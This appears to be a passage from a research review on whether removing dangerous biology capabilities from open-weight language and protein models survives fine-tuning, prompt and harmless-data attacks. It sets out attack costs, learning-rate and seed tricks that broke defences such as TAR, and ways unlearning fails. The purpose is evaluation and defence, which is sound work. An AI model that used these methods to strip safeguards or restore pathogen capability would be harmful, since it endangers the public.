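To reverse the filtering, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the removed viral sequences for 5,000 steps. They counted a model as recovered at the first checkpoint where it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The hardest case was filling in hidden letters at 3 billion parameters, where the model had not recovered at step 3,000 but had by step 5,000. Recovery there took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), or 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a standard data-centre chip. At $4 an hour, that costs $47 to $79. The ability to rank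 mutations recovered sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, which costs about $16 to $24 at the same rate.

The attacker gives up little in exchange. At 650 million parameters, recovery raised the error on non-viral proteins by at most 0.026 nats while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model further on laboratory measurements, its correlation on viral proteins came within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's.

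The prices exclude the work of finding the sequences, most of which are public. They also come from one training run per model and one kind of attack, full fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues think cheaper attacks are plausible, so $79 is an upper bound on the recovery cost. O'Brien and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound.

Even a successful attack is hard to interpret without a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) took Evo 2, an open genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data, and fine-tuned it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. Some of the dangerous capabilities improved, but there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so nobody can say how much of the capability removed by filtering the attack restored.

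### Why the lesson is cheap

The ratio to random weights for the largest protein model follows from the step counts:

recovery: 3,000 to 5,000 steps × 262,144 tokens ≈ 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens

pretraining: 150,000 steps × 2,097,152 tokens ≈ 315 billion tokens

ratio ≈ 0.25 to 0.42 percent

The attacker trains the same network as the developer did, so each token takes the same compute, and the ratio in compute equals the ratio in tokens. At $4 per H100-hour and the same efficiency, pretraining would cost about $19,000. For the 6.9-billion-parameter language model, O'Brien and colleagues report about 15,600 H100-hours of pretraining. That comes to about $62,000 at the same price, compared with roughly $50 for the attack.

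The filtered protein model therefore falls short of the random-start standard by a factor of 240 to 400. It meets the filtered-baseline standard with a ratio of one, because it is its own baseline. The model never learned the material, so a removal claim is true in the ordinary sense, but anyone with the data can teach it the material for less than $100.

The small size of the subject explains why recovery took so little training more simply than the idea that the model had the knowledge all along. Viral proteins make up 0.88 percent of the sequences. If they are about as long as the others, the unfiltered model processed roughly 2.8 billion tokens of viral protein during pretraining. The attacker needed between a quarter and a half of that, which is fairly large compared with the part of pretraining that dealt with viruses. The attacker skipped the other 99 percent of pretraining because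 the developer had already done it and given away the result.

This argument is rough, since a model may learn late material more or less efficiently than early material, but it suggests why the random-start standard is so hard for a useful model to meet. A dangerous subject usually makes up a small part of the training data. Unless something actively obstructs learning, teaching it afterwards should take a similarly small share of the total training compute, however thorough the filter was.

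General competence also carries over without any forbidden data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed 33 percent of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

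O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make a filtered model harder to teach. They had another language model rewrite the dangerous papers with false facts, then mixed the rewrites into the final phase of pretraining. The false papers slowed relearning a little on multiple-choice questions. They often raised the model's score on the other tests, perhaps because they made it more familiar with the vocabulary of biology. The team found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against some other attacks, but it improved resistance to fine-tuning only slightly at best.

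The ratios above are biased in one direction because they assume that an attacker starting from random weights must repeat all of pretraining. An attacker who wanted a model that was useful only for work on viruses might need less training, though neither team tried this. The requirement that the attacker's model stay generally useful rules out this shortcut. That requirement is probably necessary for a language model, since a model that can't read English can't answer questions about virology.

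### Whether the share grows with scale

These are small models, and it would help to know how the ratio changes as models get larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical knowledge from the pretraining data of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents at every scale, and both methods became more effective as pretraining compute grew.

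Their measure of effectiveness is the share of the pretraining compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's error on medical text. If that share is one percent, filtering has set the model back a hundredfold. This measures how much medical knowledge the model lacks, but not how hard that knowledge is to restore, which depends on how fast the model learns once someone gives it the missing text.

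Filtering hurt larger models more in both the text and protein experiments, but the results conflict on how much training is needed for recovery. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of pretraining tokens to recover, and they report that Rathi and Radford had found the opposite. Maiwald and colleagues had also expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models did improve more per step, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they still needed more training to recover.

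Converting their compute figures into tokens shows how firm the trend is:

| Parameters | Tokens needed to recover | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Up to 0.13 billion | Up to 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.26 to 0.39 billion | 0.08 to 0.13% |
| 650 million | 0.92 to 1.05 billion | 0.29 to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 0.79 to 1.31 billion | 0.25 to 0.42% |

The share clearly rises up to 650 million parameters. Beyond that the ranges overlap, so the 3-billion-parameter model may have needed more or fewer tokens than the 650-million one. It certainly needed more compute, because each token takes about four times as much to process. The ability to rank mutations is better evidence that the trend continues at the top end, since it recovered after 1,000 to 1,500 steps at 3 billion parameters and after 500 to 1,000 at 650 million.

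Part of the conflict may come from the denominator, the number of pretraining tokens. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share rises whenever recovery takes more tokens. Scaling studies often give larger models more data. If one model needs twice as many recovery tokens as another but had four times as many pretraining tokens, its share is half as large even though the attack takes more data. Differences between text and proteins could also matter, and nobody seems to have tested both kinds of model under the same rules.

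Whether the share rises or falls with scale makes little practical difference for the random-start standard. If it falls, the largest models miss the standard by the widest margin. For proteins it rose, but only from under 0.04 percent to about 0.3 percent as the models grew eighty times larger, which is still far below 100 percent.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest, however, that the dollar cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If restoration still took around a billion tokens, a model a hundred times the size of their largest would cost $5,000 to $8,000 to restore, which would deter a casual attacker but hardly an organised one.

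### Reaching the filtered baseline after training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, and a developer with a finished model may not want to start again. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get the same result as filtering from a finished model.

The researchers first tested an idealised version of unlearning. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, where Korean was the language to be forgotten, and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So two models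 can behave almost identically but need very different amounts of training to restore a capability, depending on the weights they started from.

Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. The experiment suggests a recipe, which is to unlearn first and then distil the result into a fresh network. The copy picks up the behaviour on display and leaves most of the hidden knowledge behind. But it costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which only partly resets the weights:

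1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the finished model.
2. Damage a copy of it, using new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95 percent of its performance on permitted tasks, or has been once through the pretraining data.

The setting α controls how much of the old network the copy keeps. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1, the copy starts from random weights. Higher values of α slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, Lee and colleagues matched the robustness of a filtered model with 60 to 80 percent of the compute that retraining would have taken. They had to label only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

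Those results come from two synthetic tasks. The Korean task used a model with 100 million parameters, and the arithmetic task used one with 300 million, which had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues ran the attacks for 500 steps at ten learning rates and took the attacker's best score at each point. Using the best score is closer to the definition of recovery cost than averaging over attacks, but the results show only that the two kinds of model stay close for 500 steps.

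The method did less well on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and it slowed relearning compared with unlearning alone. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about five points. Other robust unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and usefulness. The team attributes the weaker result to a shortage of training. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of what Google had used, so they had to keep the damage mild at α = 0.25. At α = 0.6, the value used in comparisons on the synthetic tasks, the repaired model scored 25 percent on MMLU, which is chance.

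The explanation is plausible, and it also shows how much data the method would need at full size. On the synthetic tasks, repair at α = 0.6 took 20 to 35 percent of the pretraining data, which would be 400 to 700 billion tokens for a model trained on 2 trillion. Lee and colleagues expect that developers could afford this, particularly those who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run. But even if the method worked completely, it would only match the filtered baseline, and an attacker would then need as much training as it takes to teach a filtered model the capability.

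### The model the attacker already has

An attacker has no reason to restore a capability in one model if another model already offers it. O'Brien and colleagues tested several open models of similar size on the harder subset of WMDP-bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6 percent and OLMo-2 7B scored 58.3 percent, while the researchers' own unfiltered model scored about 43 percent. Someone who paid to undo the filtering completely would therefore end up with a worse virology assistant than they could have downloaded for free.

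The same goes for the protein models. The original ESM-2 is free to download, and Maiwald and colleagues found that, at 650 million parameters, its error on viral proteins was about the same as their unfiltered model's. If the baseline is downloading ESM-2, the denominator of the cost ratio is practically zero, so any recovery cost is enough to pass.

Taking "pass" to mean a ratio of about one or more, the three baselines give these verdicts:

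| Released model | Random weights | Filtered baseline | Best other download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, filtered (3 billion parameters) | Fails, at 0.0025 to 0.0042 | Passes, at 1 | Passes |
| Language model, filtered (6.9 billion) | Almost certainly fails, though the largest attack stopped at 0.00055 | Passes, at 1 | Passes |
| The same language model, unfiltered, with circuit breaking | Fails | Fails, at below about 0.1 | Passes |
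| The same language model, unfiltered, with no protection | Fails, at 0 | Fails, at 0 | Passes |

The last column measures whether the release makes an attacker better off. That doesn't test for removal, because a model with nothing removed passes, but it may be the more important question for a policymaker. Still, a developer can pass just by being behind its competitors, and two developers with equally dangerous models can each cite the other's model as the reason their own does no harm.

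The same baseline is harder to meet for a model ahead of every other open release. Suppose a developer filters out virology but releases the open model with the strongest general reasoning. An attacker who teaches it virology may get a better assistant than any amount of fine-tuning could produce from older models. The release has then made the attacker's job easier, even though the filtering was perfect and the ratio to the filtered baseline is still one.

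Whether a model passes also changes with time. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so the best alternative can only improve and the cost of starting from it can only fall. A model that fails at release may pass a year later only because someone else has published a more dangerous one.

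## The data an attacker is assumed to have

The estimates of about $50 and $79 for undoing data filtering cover only computing. Both assume that the attacker already has the training data: thousands of biology papers in one case and hundreds of thousands of viral protein sequences in the other. Attacks on unlearned models often need far less data, sometimes only a few harmless examples. Saying that a capability takes 500 training steps to restore therefore means little unless the definition also specifies what data the attacker may use.

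A data budget should set the amount of data, in examples or tokens. The two counts can differ because an attacker can train on the same text repeatedly, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their biology papers. The budget should also state whether the attacker may use documents containing the removed material, other documents on the subject, or only text about something else. Quality matters too, since a clean set of expert answers may restore more of the capability than the same number of web pages. The definition must also specify whether the cost of finding and cleaning the data counts as part of the attack.

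The closeness of the attacker's data to the removed knowledge deserves the most care, because it determines whether an attack recovers that knowledge or teaches it again. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on a virology textbook, and the model then passes a virology exam. The model may have recovered what it knew before, or it may have learned the material from the textbook. Either result serves the attacker, but the developer's removal claim is false in the first case and may be true in the second. Researchers can distinguish the two by keeping the exam answers out of the training data, or by fine-tuning a model that never had the knowledge on the same data and measuring how much it learns.

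### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger kept the answers out of the training data by choosing facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. Their test has four steps:

1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Split them at random into five groups of 157.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the fifth.

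The model cannot learn the held-out answers from the training data, so any it recovers must still have been in the weights. The unlearning method suppressed all five groups together, so reversing its effect on four may also reverse it on the fifth.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with three unlearning methods. One was RMU. Another combined gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text but ran the attack and the test as multiple-choice questions. They tried six learning rates, kept the best result, and averaged over two choices of held-out group. Their measure compares the unlearned model with the original after the same attack:

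recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the attacked unlearned model ÷ held-out accuracy of the attacked original model

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. The attack recovered most of the historical dates even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent.

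The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scored 60 percent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 53 percent. If only the score above the 25 percent expected from guessing counts as knowledge, the attack would still have restored 79 percent of what was lost.

The result was different for a fourth set of facts, made-up names and birth years that Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35 percent for the other two methods, not far above chance. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so later training can easily remove them. If so, benchmarks that use invented facts taught by fine-tuning make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining,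 though the evidence for this comes from one dataset.

The made-up birthdays also allowed two checks on the test. Deeb and Roger first ran the attack on a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2 percent on the held-out ones, so the training questions revealed little about the held-out answers. For the second check, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so they knew the facts were still in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35 percent, and the attack quickly raised it to 83 percent.

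A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a capability was removed, although a high one refutes the claim. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not help recover the others. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) also describes concurrent work in which the internal accessibility of knowledge predicted how much a model would recover but did not reliably show which facts. The test also works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger concede that they couldn't split a skill such as coding into parts that give no help with one another, and many of the dangerous capabilities people worry about are skills.

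Later work has questioned whether higher accuracy on held-out questions shows that a model has recovered knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a popular benchmark about invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have already learned anything about those authors. Yet its accuracy rose significantly on benchmark questions it had not seen, presumably because it picked up patterns in how the questions were written. A rise on held-out questions is therefore evidence of recovery only if a model that never had the knowledge improves less. Deeb and Roger could run that control for made-up birthdays, but for real historical events they would have needed a filtered baseline, meaning a comparable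 model that had never been trained on text about those events.

Some newer unlearning methods do better on held-out facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests one, JensUn, with forgotten questions on five topics. After fine-tuning on two of the topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Fine-tuning on harmless data restored more. In a separate test, questions unrelated to the forgotten ones raised one model's score on the forgotten facts to 58 percent.

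### Recovery from harmless data, or none

Feng and colleagues describe a 2024 attack of this sort by Łucki and colleagues, on a model whose WMDP-bio score had been lowered from 64.4 to 29.9 percent with RMU. Fine-tuning the model on just five examples from the retain set, the material that unlearning was supposed to leave alone, brought the score back to 62.4 percent. Five harmless examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model after unlearning.

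It is harder to say how much knowledge survived. Feng and colleagues attacked unlearned models in a similar way and scored them by two methods. The models mostly regained their old accuracy when they only had to pick a letter from A to D. Recovery was much weaker when the scoring compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer, particularly for an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that only 40 to 47 percent of recovered WMDP answers looked genuine when the model had to write them out. The rest contradicted themselves or were incoherent. The success threshold in a recovery cost should therefore probably require written answers as well as letters.

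The clearest evidence that harmless data can restore forgotten material comes from image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain without the forgotten examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. They then applied unlearning to 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which left the networks about 50 percent accurate on those pictures. Fine-tuning on only the other 49,500 photographs raised that accuracy to nearly 100 percent for several unlearning methods. A network retrained from scratch without the 500 pictures also started at about 50 percent, but the same fine-tuning did not improve it. The data and the attack were the same, so the difference must come from information that remained in the unlearned weights.

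Siddiqui and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition of tamper resistance:

accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ≤ accuracy of the retrained model after the same attack

A cost ratio with a filtered baseline fixes the score and compares the resources the two attackers need to reach it, while this rule gives both attackers the same data and compares their scores. The advantage of fixing the data is that, however much the retrained model learns from it, only the amount by which its score exceeds the baseline's counts against the developer.

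A retrained network labels ordinary aeroplanes correctly without having seen them, so an attacker has nothing to recover. The effect appears only with unusual pictures, which a network has to memorise, as it would a fact that nobody could guess. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that methods that moved the weights further from the original resisted the attack better, though the most resistant methods reduced accuracy on new pictures the most.

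The attacker in this experiment had no forgotten examples but had 99 percent of the original training set. When Siddiqui and colleagues substituted photographs that the network had never trained on, the recovery was somewhat weaker. A definition that allows "retained data only" may therefore overstate what an attacker without the developer's data could recover. But O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking with Wikipedia text, which anyone can download for free.

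Some attacks need no data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes work that restored forgotten image classes without any examples, by probing the network's internal representations and updating only its final layer. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier findings that quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory) can revive unlearned knowledge in language models. They suggest that unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding undoes the change. Their own image classifiers did not recover when quantised.

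It is also unclear what makes harmless text effective. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark, uses training text that doesn't contain the answers to the test questions. All of it had some effect, and recovery was stronger when the text overlapped more with the unlearned data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject matter. Text about other people in the same format brought the forgotten answers back, but text about the same people in a different format did not. Feng and colleagues likewise found that recovery usually took fewer examples when the attacker's data had the same format as the data used for unlearning.

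A data budget that only bans text on the forbidden subject could leave the attacker with the most effective data. Any recovery of the capability from harmless text counts against an unlearning method, but failure to recover it might just mean that the evaluators chose the wrong text format. Evaluators should vary the format as they vary the learning rate.

### When the data costs more than the computing

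With a filtered model, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families from the pretraining data of a 650-million-parameter protein model hurt its performance mainly on those families, with little effect on others. Training on other families did little to make up for the missing ones, so the attacker's fine-tuning data probably has to include the family of interest.

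Maiwald and colleagues also removed retroviruses from the fine-tuning data and measured how much compute it took to restore performance on the remaining viruses. Retroviruses accounted for most of the damage that filtering had done, so they might have distorted the original estimate. Recovery took about as much compute without them at every model size up to 3 billion parameters, so the low compute requirement did not depend on having retrovirus data.

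This test shows that an attacker interested in other viruses can do without retrovirus data. Finding out what keeping that data secret would achieve requires a different test, the protein version of Deeb and Roger's, which would train the model on everything else and then score it on retroviruses. There is some reason to expect partial recovery, at least on some tasks, because training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed part of the gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations.

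Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of locating and curating sequences out of their estimate. They consider this reasonable for proteins, where most relevant data is public, but warn that it may not be for other models. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues think good data could become the main bottleneck. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than the relatively harmless stand-in data in WMDP. But they say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effectiveness.

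Including the price of data can reverse a conclusion about whether a capability has been removed. In a hypothetical example, the compute for an attack costs $5 on an unlearned model and $50 on a filtered one, while a suitable collection of papers costs $20,000.

| What the attacker pays for | Unlearned model | Filtered baseline | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $5 | $50 | 0.1 |
| Computing and papers, if both attacks need the papers | $20,005 | $20,050 | 0.998 |
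| Computing and papers, if harmless text is enough for the unlearned model | $5 | $20,050 | 0.00025 |

Under the second row, a developer could pass with almost any unlearning method, because the same large data cost is added to both sides and hides the difference in computing costs. The third row is closer to what the experiments with harmless data suggest. An attacker who only has to uncover knowledge still in the model can skip the papers, and the unlearned model then does far worse against the baseline than the computing costs imply. To find the attacker's true minimum cost, evaluators have to run the harmless-data attack even when they have dangerous data.

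Data also differs from computing in that attackers can share it. The first attacker may spend $20,000 on a collection, but if that person posts it online, the next one pays nothing for it. Attackers can also use a developer's filter to find the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents it had filtered out. A recovery cost that includes data therefore applies only to a particular date, since it can fall as soon as someone publishes the data.

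This is the reasoning behind proposals to control data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort pathogen data by how much each type would add to a model's dangerous capabilities. They argue that where computing and code are easy to get, data may be one of the best places to intervene. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. Maiwald and colleagues see their results as encouraging for data controls, because their models needed data from a viral family to perform well on that family.

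The controls would restrict only an estimated 1 percent of biological data, the part that links pathogen sequences to dangerous properties, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Jaspreet Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal. This narrow scope keeps the burden on researchers low, although *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post, raises the question of how the scheme would have worked early in a pandemic. The narrow scope also limits what the controls can do for models already released. Maiwald and colleagues restored their models with plain sequences from public sources, and restricting new data would not have stopped that. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu adds that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is risky, so some developers guess what to exclude. Controls look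 most useful for data that nobody has published yet, where obtaining the data could become a real part of the recovery cost.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker who has the relevant text may not need to train the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from dangerous-biology papers and had another language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for one with the abstract. The tested model was given only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book version, which shows that they could still read and use the facts that filtering had removed.

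Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even when they were given the answer. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined their fine-tuning attack with the open-book test, none of the defences held.

Whether this counts as restoring a capability depends on what the definition is for. If the success threshold is an open-book score, a filtered model reaches it in zero training steps. It then fails any standard based on an attacker's budget, and the ratio of its training steps to a filtered baseline's is zero divided by zero. A filtered model with circuit breaking would do better because it fails to use what it reads, even though it contains just as much knowledge. An open-book threshold therefore rewards suppression, which a removal standard is supposed to distinguish from removal. A closed-book threshold avoids this problem but excludes an attack that anyone with a search engine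 can try.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. That is a good reason to leave simple look-up out of a removal claim. The argument is weaker when the attacker can find the papers but can't understand or combine them, since explaining them is the help that a capable model provides. Questions that become trivial once the abstract is provided can't measure that help.

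Prompts can also carry information that no reader would notice. Łucki and colleagues had searched for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's WMDP-bio score to nearly 55 percent. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed for that score with the information such a string could hold:

needed: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

available: 100 tokens × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

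So the string could hold the answers, and the high score might not show that the model had retained them. To show that this was possible, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used it to search for a string. Adding that string before the questions raised the score of an untouched copy of the same model from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

Having room for the answers doesn't mean that the answers were there. An attacker who doesn't know them has to get them from somewhere, and in this demonstration they came from a model that had been trained on the test. The search method used by Łucki and colleagues also drew on the model from before unlearning. Few attackers would have that model, and those who did would have no reason to attack the unlearned one. A data budget should therefore list the other models an attacker may use, as well as the text.

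Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information an attack may add to the model through training or the prompt. They admit that their own measures of it are rough. For a claim that a capability was removed, the budget should be too small for the attacker to supply the missing knowledge, or the baseline model should receive the same information. For a claim about misuse, there is no reason to limit the budget, since a real attacker will supply whatever they can find. The cost of finding that information should be included in the total cost of restoring the capability.

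## Steps, compute and money as measures of the attack

A definition that fixes the attacker's data must also limit how much the attacker can train on that data. Papers on tamper resistance (a released model's ability to withstand changes to its weights) usually state this limit in training steps. Steps are easy to count, but one 500-step attack can need more than a hundred times as much compute as another.

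### What a step costs

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one training step takes

compute per step ≈ 6 × parameters × examples per batch × tokens per example

The number of tokens used per training step varies widely across three published attacks. In one, each step trains an eight-billion-parameter model on six exam questions, or about 600 tokens if each question is 100 tokens long. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or 32,768 tokens. Maiwald and colleagues used 262,144 tokens per step on their largest protein model.

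| Attack data | Parameters | Tokens per step | FLOP per step | FLOP for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 8 billion | About 600 | 2.9 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Biology papers | 6.9 billion | 32,768 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 262,144 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The protein attack uses the smallest model but takes about 160 times as much compute per step as the exam attack. O'Brien and colleagues say attack configurations are difficult to compare. They compared theirs with earlier ones by unique examples, steps, and steps times batch size, and theirs was the largest on all three measures. Steps times batch size still counts a short question and a long passage equally. Counting tokens accounts for length, and counting FLOP accounts for both length and model size.

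Chip-hours depend on the efficiency of the attacker's set-up as well as the amount of compute. The attack with biology papers took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, for roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a similar amount of compute would take about 12 hours on one H100, an older chip. Slower software or time spent on testing could explain the difference.

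The cost in dollars also depends on the rental price of the chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimated about $50 for the attack with biology papers, while *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives about $200. Over 34 chip-hours, those estimates work out to about $1.50 and $5.90 an hour. Attackers care about dollars, but dollar figures go out of date as computing gets cheaper. It seems best to report FLOP and convert to dollars at a stated price and date.

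The same post splits the compute an attack needs into the compute per step and the number of steps. The compute per step rises in proportion to the model's size if the batch size stays the same. How the number of steps changes with model size is unknown for most safeguards, and the protein experiments show this only for filtering.

### One attack at five learning rates

The outcome also depends on the attacker's settings, as the history of a defence called TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) shows. TAR first unlearns dangerous knowledge by pushing the model's activations on text containing it towards random directions. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks, much as Henderson and colleagues did, and adjusts the weights so that the unlearning survives them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method robust to its developers'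 red-teaming. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main claim for TAR as resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, tested with 28 attacks.

In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues attacked TAR and nine other defended models at five learning rates. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,020 WMDP-bio questions and tested on 255 others. A full run took 510 steps, which is three passes through the training questions in batches of six. A run ended early if the model scored over 60 percent or its perplexity, a measure of error on ordinary text, doubled. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs for an undefended Llama model, for TAR, and for GradDiff, an unlearning method built on gradient ascent.

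| Learning rate | Undefended | TAR | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | Only 31% after 510 | Only 44% after 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 126 | 223 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 76 | 90 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 66 | 70 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 66 | 50 |

At the lowest rate, TAR's score rose only from 29 to 31 percent in 510 steps, but at the two highest rates it passed 60 percent after about 66 steps. As with RMU, testing only at the lowest rate would have been misleading.

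The figure of 510 is where the training data ran out. The sum of the learning rate over all steps, including warmup and decay, roughly indicates how far the weights could move. At the three middle learning rates, the attack broke TAR when this sum reached between 0.0004 and 0.0005. The run at the lowest rate ended at about 0.00026, so it probably failed because it stopped too soon.

Averages can mislead too. GradDiff's average of 223 steps has a standard deviation of 248, which is what two runs of about 80 steps and one that never reached the target would produce. No run took close to 223 steps, and an attacker would keep the result of a quick one. Results at a single rate also don't reliably rank the defences. GradDiff looks more durable than TAR at the three middle rates and less durable at the highest, although with three runs each these differences may be noise.

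When each model is attacked at the learning rate that is worst for it, the attacker needs about seven times as many steps against TAR as against the undefended model. That is a real delay, but the attack still takes far fewer than 5,000 steps.

### Repeating an attack that had failed

Changing the random seed was enough to break TAR. Qi and colleagues used the released model and the developers' own code to rerun three of the original attacks, five times each with different seeds. Each run lasted 1,000 steps in batches of 32 or 64. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought the WMDP-bio score back to about 45 percent. In the reruns, the best run of each attack passed 60 percent, close to the original model's score. The developers' figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they had reported their results accurately but had not repeated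 the attacks enough.

RepNoise, a defence against fine-tuning a model to answer harmful questions, had a similar problem. Its developers tested it without shuffling the training data, so their attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and found that, at two learning rates, the most harmful of five runs did almost as much damage as an attack on the undefended model.

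A small change to the learning-rate schedule made the attack on TAR reliable. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate over the first 30 steps and then held it constant, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues raised the rate over 100 steps instead and then let it decline, and the attack succeeded consistently. Judging by the training curves, this worked because TAR produces enormous gradients in the first few steps, which probably push the weights off course, and smaller early steps avoid this. The improved attack used the same 1,000 steps, batch size and data as one of the originals, so it needed no extra compute. It also largely worked with ordinary biology text that TAR was never meant to remove. TAR's developers had found that low-rank fine-tuning largely broke the defence, but they did not stress this when they stated their claim.

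*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as common. It cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that defences have withstood at most several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

### Why a filtered model reached 60 percent in 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues also attacked the strictly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues. The model passed 60 percent after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate, although its developers had reported resistance for up to 10,000 steps. Both results can be correct because the two teams ran very different attacks.

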